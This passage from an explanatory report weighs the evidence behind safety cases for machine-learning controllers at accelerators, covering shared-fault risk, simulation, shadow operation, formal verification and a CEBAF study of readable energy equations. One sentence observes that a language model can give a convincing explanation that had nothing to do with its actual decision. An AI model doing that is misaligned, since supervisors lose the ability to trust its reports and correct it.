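| Monitoring | Compare expected and measured positions, add up losses at each point every day, and record every handover |

The claim about damage depends mostly on the protection system. Suppose the controller chooses a dangerous setting once in 1,000 hours and the loss monitors miss one such event in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, damage occurs about once in a million hours.

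Suppose that in 1 per cent of the dangerous cases, a single fault both misleads the controller and disables the loss monitors, for example because the two systems share a power supply or a cable route. Those cases alone would cause damage once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the original estimate. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the two systems share as little as possible, which more testing of the controller would not provide.

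Activation needs a separate argument, because the loss monitors do not trip on losses below their limit. Daily loss totals would reveal a small but lasting increase, provided someone has decided beforehand how large an increase requires a return to manual tuning.

Falling back to the conventional correction does not help if a position monitor is faulty, because it uses the same monitors as the learned correction. The safe response is then to stop the beam or to leave the magnet settings unchanged while an operator investigates, and the safety case has to specify which.

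### What each kind of evidence supports

Simulation lets engineers test a controller against thousands of faults that they could not safely create on the machine, such as a frozen monitor or a magnet with reversed polarity. Passing these tests is good evidence that the controller handles the faults the engineers thought of, as the simulation represents them. It is much weaker evidence of how often the controller will succeed on the real machine, where the ARES policies did far worse than in simulation.

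Shadow operation uses real readings, including the noise and drift that a simulation may leave out. Because these readings do not reflect the new controller's actions, shadow operation is better for ruling a system out than for approving one. It ruled out the fault predictors at the Spallation Neutron Source, for example.

A trial at low beam current tests the complete loop of controller, magnets and beam while a mistake can do little harm, but it does not test effects that grow with the current. Particles in a dense beam repel one another more strongly, which changes the focusing, and an intense beam can disturb the instruments. A low-current test at TT40 might well have passed, because the interference that tripped the magnet came from the intense beam. The current should therefore rise in steps, with a decision at each step about whether the earlier results still apply.

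*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every permitted input. The proof can be simple for a small network. Take a controller of the kind used at KARA, reduced to two readings:

push = 0.5 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 max(0, x₁ + x₂)

If each reading lies between −1 and 1, each of the two maximums lies between 0 and 2. The push must therefore lie between −0.6 and 1.0 whatever the beam does, which is a firmer guarantee than any number of trials could give.

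But the proof covers only the size of the push. To prove that the pushes make an oscillation smaller, engineers would also need equations for how the beam responds, and the proof would be only as reliable as those equations. A proof about a network also no longer applies once the network's weights change. It is often more practical to limit the network's output with a few lines of ordinary code and verify those lines, because retraining doesn't change them.

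### An equation that an operator can check

Tennant also wants supervisors to be able to ask why the system did something, such as reducing the beam current in one hall, and get an answer in plain language. But a language model can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, tested a form of explanation that is easier to check. Their controllers learn an equation during training, which an operator can compare with known physics.

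The test used a simulation of CEBAF's north linac, which has 197 accelerating cavities. The controller sets the strength of the field in each one. Stronger fields produce more heat and can cause arcs that stop the beam, but the total energy gain has to stay within 2 MeV of 1,050 MeV. It follows the formula

E = Σᵢ Gᵢℓᵢ

where Gᵢ is the field strength in cavity i and ℓᵢ is its length. A cavity half a metre long with a field of 10 megavolts per metre adds 5 MeV.

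The controller has to learn this formula from data. It starts with a list of possible terms, such as Gᵢ and Gᵢ², and adjusts their weights until the sum predicts the observed energies. Training then penalises the policy for choosing fields whose predicted energy is outside the permitted band. After training, the weights of the squared terms should be close to zero, and those of the simple terms should match the cavities' known properties. An engineer who found a large weight on a squared term would know that the model was wrong.

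Colen and colleagues compared this method with two others. One used a neural network to predict the energy, so an operator could not read how the prediction was made. The other was a standard algorithm with the energy penalty included in its reward. They trained each method eight times for each goal, with 50,000 steps per run. The table shows how many runs ended with the energy in the permitted band.

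| Goal | Standard algorithm | Neural network for energy | Readable equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less heat | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Fewer beam trips | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Both | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Using the readable equation reduced reliability only slightly, and its weights were close to the true values in the simulation. It also predicted the energy better for settings far from those the controller had chosen. It did best of the three in a harder test, where the operator could change the relative importance of heat and trips.

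The readable equation shows that the training used a correct model of the energy, but a separate neural network still sets the 197 field strengths, and nobody can tell how it arrives at them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the conclusion of Colen and colleagues that an operator can verify that the controller bases its decisions on correct physics. Two of the 24 runs with a readable equation missed the energy band. The published weights are averages over all the runs, so they don't show whether the equation was wrong in those two or the policy failed despite a correct equation.

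The equation also covers the part of the problem that engineers already understood best. The controller learned about heat and trips through its reward but produced no equation for either. An equation for trips would be more valuable for a safety case, because the trip rate varies from cavity to cavity and engineers have had to estimate it from past faults. On a real machine, they would have no true values to compare that equation with.
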